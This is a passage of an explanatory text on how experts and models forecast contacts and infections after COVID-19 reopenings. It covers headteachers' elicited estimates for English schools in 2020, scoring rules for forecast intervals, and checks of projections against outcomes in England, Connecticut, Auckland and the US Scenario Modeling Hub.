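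The evidence about discussion is less direct. McAndrew and Reich cite research in which forecasters became more accurate when they could explain their reasoning to one another, but that research did not test the Sheffield method. For a school reopening with only a handful of test questions, weighting the experts equally is a reasonable default, preferably after they have discussed why they disagree.

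A modeller without experts could ask a language model for priors. *Using Large Language Models to Suggest Informative Prior Distributions in Bayesian Statistics* (2025) describes a problem and a statistical model to each of three language models, asks for priors, and measures how well those priors agree with data. This test is sensible for a familiar problem, such as risk factors for a disease, but for a new intervention the data it requires do not exist until the intervention has begun.

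### English headteachers and the reopening of 1 June 2020

On 1 June 2020, English primary schools began to reopen to the youngest children and to Year 6 (ages 10 and 11). Teachers kept them in small groups called bubbles. In *A novel approach for evaluating contact patterns and risk mitigation strategies*, Sparks, Aspinall and colleagues (2021) used Cooke's method to estimate how many contacts pupils and staff had in school before the epidemic and after the reopening.

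Staff from 34 schools, most of them heads or deputy heads, volunteered through a Royal Society network. The schools were about a third larger than the national average, and all but one were state schools. An elicitation normally involves a meeting of one to three days. Because of the lockdown, the team instead held a video briefing for 17 of the experts, answered questions by email and interviewed six people.

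Twenty-seven experts completed the seven test questions. The two best calibrated scored 0.18, the score for having two true answers beyond the same end of the 90 per cent ranges. The worst scored about four in a billion, meaning all seven true answers lay beyond the same end. Sparks and colleagues did not drop low scorers, but three people still held about 60 per cent of the weight. The combined distribution scored 0.53, better than any individual, but its ranges were wider. That score comes from the same seven questions as the weights, so it is weak evidence of accuracy on other questions.

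A contact meant a face-to-face conversation or interaction within one metre for at least five minutes. The table shows mean contacts per day in school.

| Group | Before the epidemic | After reopening | Reported fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nursery, Reception and Year 1 | 15 | 8 | 53% |
| Years 2–6 | 18 | 7 | 62% |
| Teachers and teaching assistants | 25 | 10 | 60% |
| Other staff | 11 | 4 | 64% |
| Contacts between adults | 12 | 3 | 80% |

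Two of the percentages do not match the means. A fall from 15 to 8 is a 47 per cent reduction, so the 53 per cent for younger children may be the share of contacts that remained. The 80 per cent for adults fits the medians, which fell from 10 to 2. The overall pattern is plausible because the interviewed staff found older children easier to keep apart and said teachers avoided colleagues from other bubbles.

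Sparks and colleagues found that the teachers' estimates for normal times were comparable with those from contact surveys. The POLYMOD survey, for instance, gives 14.8 contacts a day for children aged 5 to 9. But POLYMOD counts short conversations and contacts outside school, so similar totals do not show that the teachers were right. Sensors worn by pupils in four US elementary schools gave higher counts, 26 to 38 contacts of five minutes or more, partly because they can register people up to three metres apart.

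The team also had to separate uncertainty from variation. When they pooled the answers about a typical young child before the epidemic, the 90 per cent range was 7 to 75 contacts. This range reflected both real differences between schools and different ideas of what counted as a contact, and Sparks and colleagues considered it unsuitable for an epidemic model. They therefore combined each expert's median with estimates of the least and most contacts any child would have, which gave a range of 8 to 35. That range describes differences between children, so using it as the uncertainty in the average would make the prior far too wide.

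#### Which answers were forecasts

The experts submitted their attendance forecasts by 27 May, before the reopening, and answered the questions about contacts afterwards. Sparks and colleagues place the attendance forecasts before the main elicitation, and *Alternative COVID-19 mitigation measures in school classrooms* (Woodhouse, Aspinall and colleagues, 2022) dates the contact estimates to June and July, when 30 to 40 per cent of the invited children had returned. The contact estimates are therefore judgements about schools that were already open. They could serve as a prior for a later reopening, but they are not evidence that teachers can predict contacts.

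The attendance forecasts can be compared with what happened.

| Share attending | 5% point | Median | 95% point | Experts' own schools | England |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invited pupils, 1 June | 3.3% | 34.5% | 63.5% | 40.1% | 34.4% |
| Teachers, 1 June | 16.1% | 50.2% | 99.8% | 57.6% | 40.0% |
| Invited pupils, 15 June | 5.9% | 47.8% | 83.6% | No data | About 35% |

The median for pupils on 1 June was almost exactly right, which Sparks and colleagues took as a sign that teachers forecast well, but it was one success among three forecasts. Attendance on 15 June was well below the median forecast and did not reach 45 per cent until 2 July. The gap between forecast and outcome for teachers is harder to interpret because the national figures may have included secondary schools. All the outcomes fell within the 90 per cent ranges, but these were wide enough to include almost any result. Some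 of the experts had surveyed parents before answering, which is a good reason to consult them but means their success depended less on judgement.

The contact factor also depends on attendance. Only three of the seven year groups were invited back, and many of those children stayed at home, so typically 15 to 20 per cent of pupils were present. If each of them had 40 to 50 per cent of their usual contacts, the average across all pupils was 0.06 to 0.10 of normal. In the invented population, a school factor of 0.08 raises R from 0.66 to only 0.74. A modeller who overlooked absent pupils and used 0.4 would get an R of 1.17. Eliciting attendance and contacts per attending pupil separately, then multiplying them, is therefore safer.

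#### What teachers expected in September

Sparks and colleagues also asked 18 teachers to forecast children's contacts when all pupils returned in September. Eight expected contacts to be halfway between the June level and normal, six expected them to be at or nearer the June level, and four expected them to be nearer normal.

Woodhouse and colleagues quantified the middle view for their model of infections in classrooms. They mixed the distributions for normal times and for June in equal parts, which gave a mean of 11.6 contacts per pupil, compared with 16.7 in normal times. They considered this similar to the 15.1 contacts that school-age children reported in the CoMix survey that autumn, but noted that the survey defined contacts differently.

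The teachers' forecast looks less accurate when each figure is compared with its own baseline. The forecast was 69 per cent of normal, while the survey figure was 98 per cent of the POLYMOD value of 15.4. The survey included secondary pupils and contacts outside school, so the teachers may still have been right about their own classrooms. But the gap suggests that a forecast based on their view would have underestimated how far children's contacts would recover.

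Modellers can also drop some of a prior's uncertainty when they put it into a model. In *Pupils returning to primary schools in England during 2020*, Aspinall, Sparks and colleagues (2021) estimated how many schools would have an infected person on the premises. From the teachers' answers, they assumed that 65 per cent of teachers and 58 per cent of other staff would attend in early June, and allowed for an error of only 10 per cent in the resulting staff numbers. The pooled 90 per cent range for teachers was 16 to almost 100 per cent. Much of that range reflects differences between schools, which average out nationally, but an error that the experts share would not average out.

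In this case, prevalence mattered more. For a full return in September, Aspinall and colleagues projected between 661 and 3,310 infected schools out of 16,769 if prevalence stayed at its June level, and between 2,131 and 9,743 if it quadrupled. After official data on infections in schools came out, they judged the projections realistic.

### How well experts forecast COVID-19

There is much more evidence about experts' forecasts of cases and deaths than about their forecasts of contacts. In April 2020, Recchia and colleagues asked 140 UK experts, mostly statisticians, mathematical modellers and clinicians, to predict the situation at the end of the year. For each quantity, the experts gave a range that they thought had a 75 per cent chance of containing the true value. The last two columns show how often the ranges contained the true value, for experts and for laypeople who scored in the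 top quarter on a numeracy test.

| Quantity | Experts' median | Outcome | Experts' ranges correct | Numerate laypeople's ranges correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK deaths | 30,000 | 75,346 | 36% | 16% |
| UK infections | 4 million | 6.4 million | 40% | 12% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, world | 10 | 4.55 | 42% | 10% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, UK | 9.5 | 11.8 | 57% | 27% |

The experts were overconfident, though much less so than the laypeople. The number of deaths is a direct count, but the other outcomes rely on a later estimate of the fatality rate. Recchia and colleagues recruited the experts through social media and gave them little incentive to be careful, so advisers who prepare forecasts for a government may do better. Still, they cite a review of 27 studies, most of them applied work in the experts' own fields. In every study, the experts' 90 per cent ranges contained the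 truth less than 90 per cent of the time.

Groups forecasting over shorter periods also give intervals that are too narrow, though to a lesser degree. In *Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK*, the crowd's 90 per cent intervals for cases two weeks ahead contained 69 per cent of outcomes, and its 50 per cent intervals contained 38 per cent. As a group, the self-described experts did slightly worse than the whole crowd, but there were also fewer of them.

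Averaging distributions helps because disagreement between experts widens the result. In McAndrew and Reich's weekly surveys, an average of about 19 modellers forecast US cases at the end of the week. The equally weighted average of their forecasts had 90 per cent intervals that contained the outcome all 13 times, so the intervals may have been too wide. Even so, its median was on average 51 per cent too low in the first four surveys. Recchia and colleagues also point to the 80 per cent intervals that the team published at the time. The interval for 22 March 2020 had an upper limit of 24,180 cases, but the actual number was 33,404.

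#### Expert forecasts for three US states

McAndrew and Reich also asked the experts directly about reopening. In April and May 2020, the experts predicted average daily cases three to five weeks later in three states, with and without a further loosening of restrictions. The table gives the medians and 80 per cent ranges of their predictions. The outcomes are approximate because they are calculated from the published percentage errors.

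| State and date | Without loosening | With loosening | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Georgia, 16 May | 487 (273–1,156) | 1,044 (580–2,292) | 600 |
| Texas, 13 June | 825 (231–1,608) | 1,358 (734–2,732) | 1,780 |
| Washington, 7 June | 332 (158–644) | 554 (263–1,053) | 315 |

In Washington, the second scenario was an accelerated restart in every county, but the state reopened 25 of its 39 counties. McAndrew and Reich concluded that the experts were more accurate for the scenarios closer to what the states did, with errors of 18, 23 and 5 per cent.

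This conclusion depends on how they classified Georgia. They counted it as not loosening because it extended its stay-at-home order for people at higher risk, yet they also describe it as one of three states that had begun to reopen. If Georgia counts as loosening, the experts' median was 75 per cent too high. The ranges for the two scenarios also overlap so much that the outcomes in Georgia and Washington fall within both. Three states are therefore not enough to show whether experts know how reopening affects transmission or only roughly how many cases to expect.

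#### How far to rely on experts

Experts often compare well with individual models. *Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real time* summarises three studies, one on influenza and two on COVID-19, in which human forecasters tended to predict cases better than the models chosen for comparison. But in the two COVID-19 studies, combined forecasts from several models predicted deaths better than the humans did. Experts can also answer questions that no model covers, and can do so within days. McAndrew and Reich had their first forecasts in mid-February 2020, before any large US modelling effort had published forecasts.

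Forecasting deaths is also harder than forecasting contacts, because errors in R compound. A headteacher can estimate contacts and leave the compounding to the model. This is a good argument for asking experts about contacts, but there is little direct evidence that they predict contacts well. The teachers' view of September is one of the few examples of such a prediction, and it was probably too low.

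Feedback seems to improve expert forecasts. Recchia and colleagues note that weather forecasters, who soon learn whether they were right, are particularly well calibrated. McAndrew and Reich gave their experts weekly feedback from 9 March, and the case forecasts became more accurate, although more data also became available over those weeks. People who have never reopened a school in an epidemic have had no such feedback about reopening. Recchia and colleagues also cite research in which experts whom the media consulted more often were more overconfident, so media prominence is a poor guide to skill.

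A modeller can allow for experts' overconfidence by widening their ranges. If 90 per cent intervals contain only 69 per cent of outcomes, and the distribution is roughly bell-shaped and correctly centred, its standard deviation should be about 1.6 times as large. For expert A, this widens the range for the contact factor from 0.2–0.6 to 0.14–0.84 and lowers the chance of growth from 72 to 64 per cent. Widening does not help if the experts are all wrong in the same direction, as most were about UK deaths. Only data from the reopening can then correct the centre of the prior.

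## How reopening forecasts compared with what happened

After a reopening, modellers can compare their forecasts with the hospital admissions and deaths that followed. A good forecast gives a range, so they need to score the whole range. They also need to know whether people behaved as the forecast assumed.

### Scoring a range

The simplest score is coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside the forecast intervals. About 95 per cent of outcomes should fall inside 95 per cent intervals. But a forecaster can reach that target with very wide intervals, so evaluators add a score that also rewards precision. For an interval from l to u that should contain the outcome with probability 1 − α, the interval score is:

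    IS = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance from the outcome to the interval)

The interval score is the width of the forecast interval plus, if the outcome falls outside it, a penalty of 2/α times the distance to the nearest end. Lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80 per cent interval of 80 to 200 weekly admissions, so α is 0.2. If there are 150 admissions, the score is 120, the width of the interval. If there are 250, a penalty of 10 × 50 raises it to 620. A more cautious forecaster who gave 40 to 300 would score 260 in both cases.

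The weighted interval score combines K intervals with the error of the median forecast m, where y is the outcome:

    WIS = [ ½ × |y − m| + Σ_k (α_k / 2) × IS_k ] / (K + ½)

Coverage and the weighted interval score are informative only over many outcomes, and a single reopening provides few independent ones. Twenty weekly counts after one reopening all depend on the same change in contacts, so a forecaster who misjudges that change will probably miss most of them.

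### Wrong contacts or a wrong model

A projection made for a particular scenario should have the stated coverage only if the scenario comes true. To separate errors in the scenario from errors in the model, Howerton, Contamin and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response*, suggest rerunning models with assumptions updated from later data. For a reopening, this means rerunning the model with the contacts that did occur:

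    projected − observed = (projected − rerun) + (rerun − observed)

The first bracket is the error from the assumed contacts, and the second is the error from everything else, such as the virus, immunity or reporting.

Suppose a region has 100 admissions a week and an R of 0.8. A modeller assumes that reopening will raise contacts by 50 per cent, which raises R to 1.2 and projected admissions to 207 a week after four generations of infection. Actual admissions reach 130 a week. A survey later shows that contacts rose by only 20 per cent, and rerunning the model with that figure gives an R of 0.96 and 85 admissions a week. The contact assumption therefore made the projection 122 too high, while other errors made it 45 too low. These errors partly cancelled, so the projection was only 77 too high.

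The effects of the errors multiply, so the number of admissions attributed to each error depends on which one the modeller corrects first. Ratios do not depend on the order. The assumed contacts made the projection 2.4 times too high, and everything else made it 35 per cent too low.

The contact data for the rerun must come from a separate source, such as a survey or mobile phones. If the modeller infers contacts from the same admissions, the rerun will match the admissions almost automatically. Everything else in the model must stay as it was on the day of the projection, or the rerun will also reflect what was learned later about the virus.

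### Seventeen models of one county

*Multiple models for outbreak decision support in the face of uncertainty* (Shea, Borchering and colleagues, 2023) reports how 16 research groups used 17 models in the summer of 2020 to project the effects of reopening workplaces in one imaginary US county. The county had 100,000 people, with 180 reported cases and six deaths by 15 May. The projections ran for six months from that date, with schools closed throughout. Each group submitted probability distributions for infections, deaths, the peak number of hospital patients, the chance of a new outbreak and the number of days workplaces would be closed. Shea and colleagues averaged the distributions with equal weights.

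The groups submitted their first projections in mid-June, discussed the anonymised results with an independent facilitator, and submitted new ones in July. The discussion cleared up non-epidemiological misunderstandings, such as when to start counting days of workplace closure. For the strategy that kept workplaces closed throughout, some groups had counted 184 days, while others had counted 228 or 244 because they started from the stay-at-home order or the state of emergency. Another strategy originally reopened workplaces when cases fell to 1 per cent of their peak. In several models, cases never fell that far, so the organisers raised the threshold to 5 per cent.

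| When non-essential workplaces reopen | Median infections | Median days closed |
|---|---|---|
| At once, on 15 May | 48,100 | 0 |
| Two weeks after cases peak | About 26,000 | 96 |
| When cases fall to 5% of their peak | About 16,400 | 129 |
| Not within the six months | 8,527 | 184 |

Shea and colleagues had hoped that the 5 per cent rule would shorten the closure with little harm to health, but it roughly doubled infections compared with staying closed. Even with workplaces closed, the median chance of a new outbreak was 71 per cent. Median peaks in hospital patients were similar for staying closed and for reopening two weeks after the peak, but in the averaged distributions the chance of needing more than the county's 200 beds was 11 per cent with workplaces closed and 34 per cent with the two-week reopening.

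The models' estimates of the number of infections varied widely, and a typical model's range was less than half as wide as the combined range. Most of the models ranked the options similarly, and in the combined results longer closure did better on every health outcome.

The models agreed mainly because they all assumed that closing workplaces reduces contacts and that fewer contacts mean fewer infections. A model with these assumptions will almost always rank these four strategies in the same order, though Shea and colleagues found the agreement surprising given how little anyone knew about the measures' effects. If most people had stayed at home voluntarily, the models could all have been right about the order while greatly overestimating the differences between the strategies.

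Agreement between models would be more informative for strategies with no obvious order, such as reopening schools and reopening workplaces. In the invented population of young people and adults, half-opening schools raises R more than half-opening workplaces if young people normally have 12 school contacts with each other. The two raise R equally if young people have 6 such contacts, and half-opening workplaces raises it more if they have fewer than 6. Models that used the same wrong contact matrix could therefore all give the same wrong order.

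To check the size of the projections, Shea and colleagues found 84 US counties of similar size that kept full or partial stay-at-home orders until 15 November. These counties had a median of 48 deaths, with an interquartile range of 27 to 71. The combined projection had a median of 73, with an interquartile range of 12 to 228. This is reasonable agreement for a six-month projection, although the projected median was about 50 per cent too high.

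The projected range should be wider than the spread between counties, because it includes uncertainty about things that were the same everywhere, such as how deadly the virus was. These shared factors also mean that the county results are not independent, so the 84 counties provide something closer to one test of the forecast than 84. They also test only the strategy of staying closed, so the finding that closure would cut infections by 82 per cent compared with immediate reopening is still a comparison between two modelled outcomes.

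### English primary schools, June 2020

In May 2020, Warwick modellers used data up to 12 May to project the effects of eight ways of reopening English schools from 1 June. *The impact of school reopening on the spread of COVID-19 in England* assumed that the returning year groups would mix in school with few precautions, that half-sized classes would cut transmission in proportion, and that everyone else would keep to lockdown levels of contact. R was then about 0.69 in London and 0.78 in the Midlands.

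In the model, bringing back only some year groups generally raised R by less than 0.05. Opening every school might have pushed R above 1 in the Midlands and the East of England, but probably not in London. The modellers also found that even a small increase in contacts among the rest of the population would matter more than reopening schools.

The government chose one of the smallest of the eight options. Very few school outbreaks were detected before the summer holidays, which is consistent with the projection but only weak evidence for it. Most of the invited pupils stayed at home at first, so contacts in school were well below the assumed level. An effect on R of less than 0.05 would also have been too small to detect, since official estimates of R typically had a range of about 0.2. R was probably already above 1 when all pupils returned in September. That fits the warning about contacts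 outside school, but too much else had changed by then to isolate the effect of the June reopening.

### Connecticut, summer 2020

Connecticut began to reopen on 20 May 2020. In *COVID-19 projections for reopening Connecticut*, Crawford, Li and Morozova (2020) estimated that school closures and the stay-at-home order had cut contacts by about 85 per cent. They projected a slow reopening, in which a tenth of the lost contacts returned every 30 days, and a fast one, in which a tenth returned every 14 days. By the end of August, contacts would reach about half of normal in the slow scenario and about four-fifths in the fast one. They expected the actual course of reopening to fall between the two.

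| | Slow reopening | Fast reopening | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contacts | A tenth of the loss returns every 30 days | A tenth of the loss returns every 14 days | Low, rising slowly from June to August |
| Total deaths by 1 September | 4,400–6,800 | 5,200–12,000 | 4,466 |
| Hospitals | Slight rise in patients in August | Possibly full by early September | 56 patients on 1 September |

The outcomes for deaths and hospital patients come from the State of Connecticut's *Governor Lamont Coronavirus Update September 1* (2020). Total deaths were below the fast scenario's range and barely inside the slow scenario's. Comparing totals makes the projection look more accurate than it was, because the totals include more than 3,400 people who had died before the modellers published it. The slow scenario projected roughly 1,000 to 3,400 further deaths, and there were just over 1,000.

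*Impact of close interpersonal contact on COVID-19 incidence* (Crawford, Jones and colleagues, 2021) provides an independent check on contacts in Connecticut. It used location data from about 140,000 phones a day to estimate how often people came within six feet of each other. Contacts stayed low and rose slowly over the summer, so the fast scenario did not happen. Most measures of mobility, however, were back near pre-pandemic levels by early July, probably because people were travelling again but keeping their distance. A modeller who reran the projection using mobility data to estimate contacts would have wrongly blamed the model for the error in those estimates.

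When the team put the phone contact data into a transmission model, the model reproduced the low number of summer cases. This supports the contact data, but it is not a rerun of the May projection with only the contacts changed, because the team had also refitted the model to later data and let the share of infections detected vary over time.

Forecast errors also had causes other than contacts. Morozova, Li and Crawford (2021), in *One year of modeling and forecasting COVID-19 transmission to support policymakers*, tested a later version of the model by fitting it to data up to five dates and projecting two months ahead each time, with contacts and other changing quantities held at their latest values. The early projections still overestimated the number of hospital patients, even though contacts rose during the summer, so assuming too much contact is unlikely to explain the error. Morozova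 and colleagues attributed it mainly to a sharp fall in the share of infections that were severe and to shorter hospital stays.

The May projection also treated deaths in nursing homes as if they came from infections in the general population, a flaw the team later corrected. Residents of nursing homes and similar institutions accounted for about 73 per cent of the state's deaths by the end of October, and treating their deaths this way can make the epidemic outside those institutions look larger and deadlier than it was. The slow scenario's range was probably too high because of how the projection handled severity and nursing homes as well as contacts, but the published results do not show how much each contributed.

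### England, 19 July 2021

Step 4 of England's Roadmap removed all legal limits on social contact. The government had planned it for 21 June 2021 but postponed it to 19 July as Delta, a more transmissible variant, spread. On 9 June, SPI-M-O reported that all modelling of a 21 June reopening showed a large resurgence, which could be smaller or larger than earlier waves.

Forecasts made shortly before the new date were similar. The *Ninety-third SAGE meeting on COVID-19, 07 July 2021* (2021) put R in England between 1.2 and 1.5, with about 400 hospital admissions a day. The University of Warwick's *Road Map Scenarios and Sensitivity* (2021) considered seven ways people might return to normal behaviour, and all seven led to a wave that summer. The lowest peak was 668 admissions a day (range 530 to 951) and the highest was 2,490 (range 1,270 to 4,760). LSHTM also projected a wave in every scenario.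 In Imperial College London's *Magnitude of third wave highly uncertain, suggests new analysis*, the epidemiologist Neil Ferguson called a large third wave "inevitable" if mandatory restrictions ended.

Reported cases instead peaked at 56,282 on 15 July, halved within two weeks, then levelled off and began to rise slowly in August. If each infection causes others five days later, halving in two weeks implies an R of about 0.78, which is 35 to 48 per cent below SAGE's estimate. The projections had assumed that people would mix more than they did.

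Keeling, Dyson and colleagues (2022), in *Comparison of the 2021 COVID-19 roadmap projections against public health data*, attribute the projections' error to two sudden changes in behaviour. People mixed much more during the men's European football championship in June and July. Then the "pingdemic" began, when a contact-tracing app told very large numbers of people to isolate. None of the seven scenarios included either change. Keeling and colleagues think modellers might have foreseen some effect from each, but not its size.

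The timing supports only part of this explanation. Cases lag infections by several days, so infections had probably started to fall before the reopening on 19 July. Keeling and colleagues date the pingdemic to late July, which is rather late to have started the decline. The end of the championship on 11 July fits better, and app alerts may have prolonged the fall.

Keeling and colleagues inferred "precautionary behaviour" from cases, admissions and deaths, without measuring contacts directly. This quantity includes masks, testing and isolation as well as contacts. It followed Google's data on workplaces and public transport closely in London, but less closely in the North West. The July error therefore came mainly from behaviour in this broad sense, and the evidence does not show how much came from contacts alone.

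The projections did better on admissions, which mostly stayed within the combined range of the seven scenarios. But that range was wide, with the highest projected peak nine times the lowest. Admissions plateaued at a high level for about four months, so those who expected a substantial wave were partly right. The projections clearly missed the sudden fall in cases in the second half of July.

#### Errors that cancelled

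Warwick's earlier projections had more than one error at a time, and some of those errors pulled in opposite directions.

| Date of projection | Assumed mixing | Virus and vaccines | Projected admissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 March 2021 | Too high | No Delta | Very close until late July, if transmission fell 10% in summer |
| 4 May 2021 | Too high | No Delta | Too low |
| 8 June 2021 | Too high | Delta included, but central estimates of vaccine protection too low | Too high |

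Delta was about 67 per cent more transmissible than the earlier Alpha variant. Contacts 40 per cent below the assumed level would roughly cancel that increase, since 1.67 × 0.6 is about 1. The close match of the March projection is therefore weak evidence that the modellers predicted either contacts or the virus well. The May projection assumed too much contact but was still too low, because the error about Delta had a larger effect.

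In June, the modellers ran the projection with several estimates of vaccine protection. Their central estimate was that two doses of the AstraZeneca vaccine prevented 90 per cent of hospital admissions with Delta. By July, they had raised this to 94 per cent, which lowers the risk remaining after vaccination from 10 to 6 per cent and so cuts expected admissions among people with two doses by 40 per cent. With the optimistic estimates, which later studies supported, the actual outcomes stayed inside the projection's 95 per cent range until September. Much of the June error therefore came from assumptions about immunity, and assuming too much mixing added to it.

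The Warwick models up to June assumed that behaviour would change abruptly at each step of the Roadmap. People had reacted quickly when restrictions began but returned to normal much more slowly as restrictions ended. The July scenarios therefore allowed for gradual change, although they did not predict the sudden rise and fall in mixing that month.

The effect of postponing Step 4 is harder to check because England never reopened on 21 June, so there is no outcome to compare with the forecast for that date. Imperial College London's *England’s COVID-19 roadmap successful in balancing transmission and immunity* reports an estimate that reopening then might have led to over 3,400 admissions a day at the peak, and that the delay reduced the potential peak about threefold. The delay did give more people time to get vaccinated.

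### Auckland's Delta outbreak

New Zealand's 2021 Delta outbreak is a cleaner test, because modellers fitted a model to the early part and compared its projections with later data. The outbreak began in August and stayed mostly in Auckland. After a strict lockdown, the government eased restrictions in steps while people got vaccinated. In *Using mechanistic model-based inference to understand and project epidemic dynamics*, Plank, Hendy and colleagues (2022) used a model with age groups and a single contact factor for the whole population, which they estimated week by week from reported cases. Each projection kept this factor at its latest value.

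The model fitted to cases up to 24 October correctly projected the size and timing of the November peak, about 200 cases a day. Shops and public facilities reopened on 10 November, but the estimated contact factor hardly changed, so the model's assumption of constant contacts happened to hold.

The outbreak peaked mainly because of vaccination, which the modellers could anticipate from appointments people had already booked. Immunity from vaccines was reducing R by about 14 per cent when the outbreak began, and from the October data the modellers expected this to reach 67 per cent eventually. If contacts stayed the same, that increase in immunity would lower R by more than 60 per cent. With so large a fall, a moderate error about contacts would have mattered less than usual.

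The forecast from the model fitted to cases up to 28 November was less accurate. On 3 December, all businesses could open to people with vaccine passes, but cases fell faster than projected. When Plank and colleagues later fitted the model to data up to January, they estimated that contacts had dropped just as the rules loosened. School holidays and Christmas may explain some of this.

However, a separate estimate of R that relied on fewer assumptions about transmission rose slightly after the rules changed. The model also fitted the last weeks of data poorly, so the apparent drop in contacts could be partly a model error. Without a contact survey from those weeks, it remains uncertain why the forecast was wrong. Hospital occupancy and deaths stayed within the 80 per cent range for most of the period. Plank and colleagues concluded that the model could make useful projections for up to a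 month, but not generally for longer, because nobody could specify future contacts well enough.

### Two years of US scenarios

The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub published 14 rounds of projections between February 2021 and November 2022, so they can be checked against far more outcomes than projections for any single reopening. In each round, four to nine teams projected cases, hospital admissions and deaths under four scenarios, 12 to 52 weeks ahead.

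Howerton and colleagues first checked the scenarios' assumptions against later data. Each round usually varied two assumptions, such as vaccine uptake and the transmissibility of a variant, giving each a low and a high value. The true value fell between the low and high values for 14 of the 19 assumptions they could check. Unexpected changes in the dominant variant made the scenarios out of date in seven of the 14 rounds, after 22 weeks on average.

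They then scored the projections only for weeks before an unexpected variant became dominant, and only for the scenarios closest to what happened. In the table, a relative weighted interval score below 1 means the Hub's projections scored better than the comparison forecast.

| | Cases | Admissions | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score relative to a forecast of no change | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| Score relative to forecasts made four weeks ahead | 1.48 | 1.41 | 2.04 |
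| Coverage of combined 95% intervals | 79% | 80% | 78% |
| Coverage of a typical model's 95% intervals | 40% | 42% | 42% |

The combined projections were clearly better than assuming no change and far more reliable than a typical single model, but their intervals were still too narrow. The four-week forecasts did better partly because they could use more recent data. Howerton and colleagues also tested whether the median projection got the direction of the epidemic right, and found that it correctly identified only 24 per cent of the increases. This is a serious weakness for planning a reopening, because an increase is the main risk.

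The scenarios closest to reality did not always give the best projections. Howerton and colleagues expected them to score best, but they did so in only 57 per cent of comparisons. In the other 43 per cent, projections from scenarios with less accurate assumptions, or for weeks after a new variant had taken over, scored as well or better. This can happen when errors cancel, as they did in Warwick's March projection.

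The Hub's projections performed worst during the Delta wave of 2021, although its assumptions about Delta's transmissibility were about right. Howerton and colleagues list several likely causes, including unexpectedly fast loss of vaccine protection, other differences between Delta and earlier variants, and changes in behaviour. They did not measure how much each contributed. The projections for the first Omicron wave were much better, perhaps because people's behaviour was fairly stable and data from South Africa had already shown how the variant spread.

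The scenarios most relevant to reopening were in Rounds 3 to 5, which varied the level of restrictions. Round 3 projections missed increases during the Alpha wave, while Round 4 projected a wave that was too large and lasted too long. Howerton and colleagues lacked the data to judge which assumptions about restrictions were most accurate, so they could not tell whether wrong assumptions about contacts caused either error.
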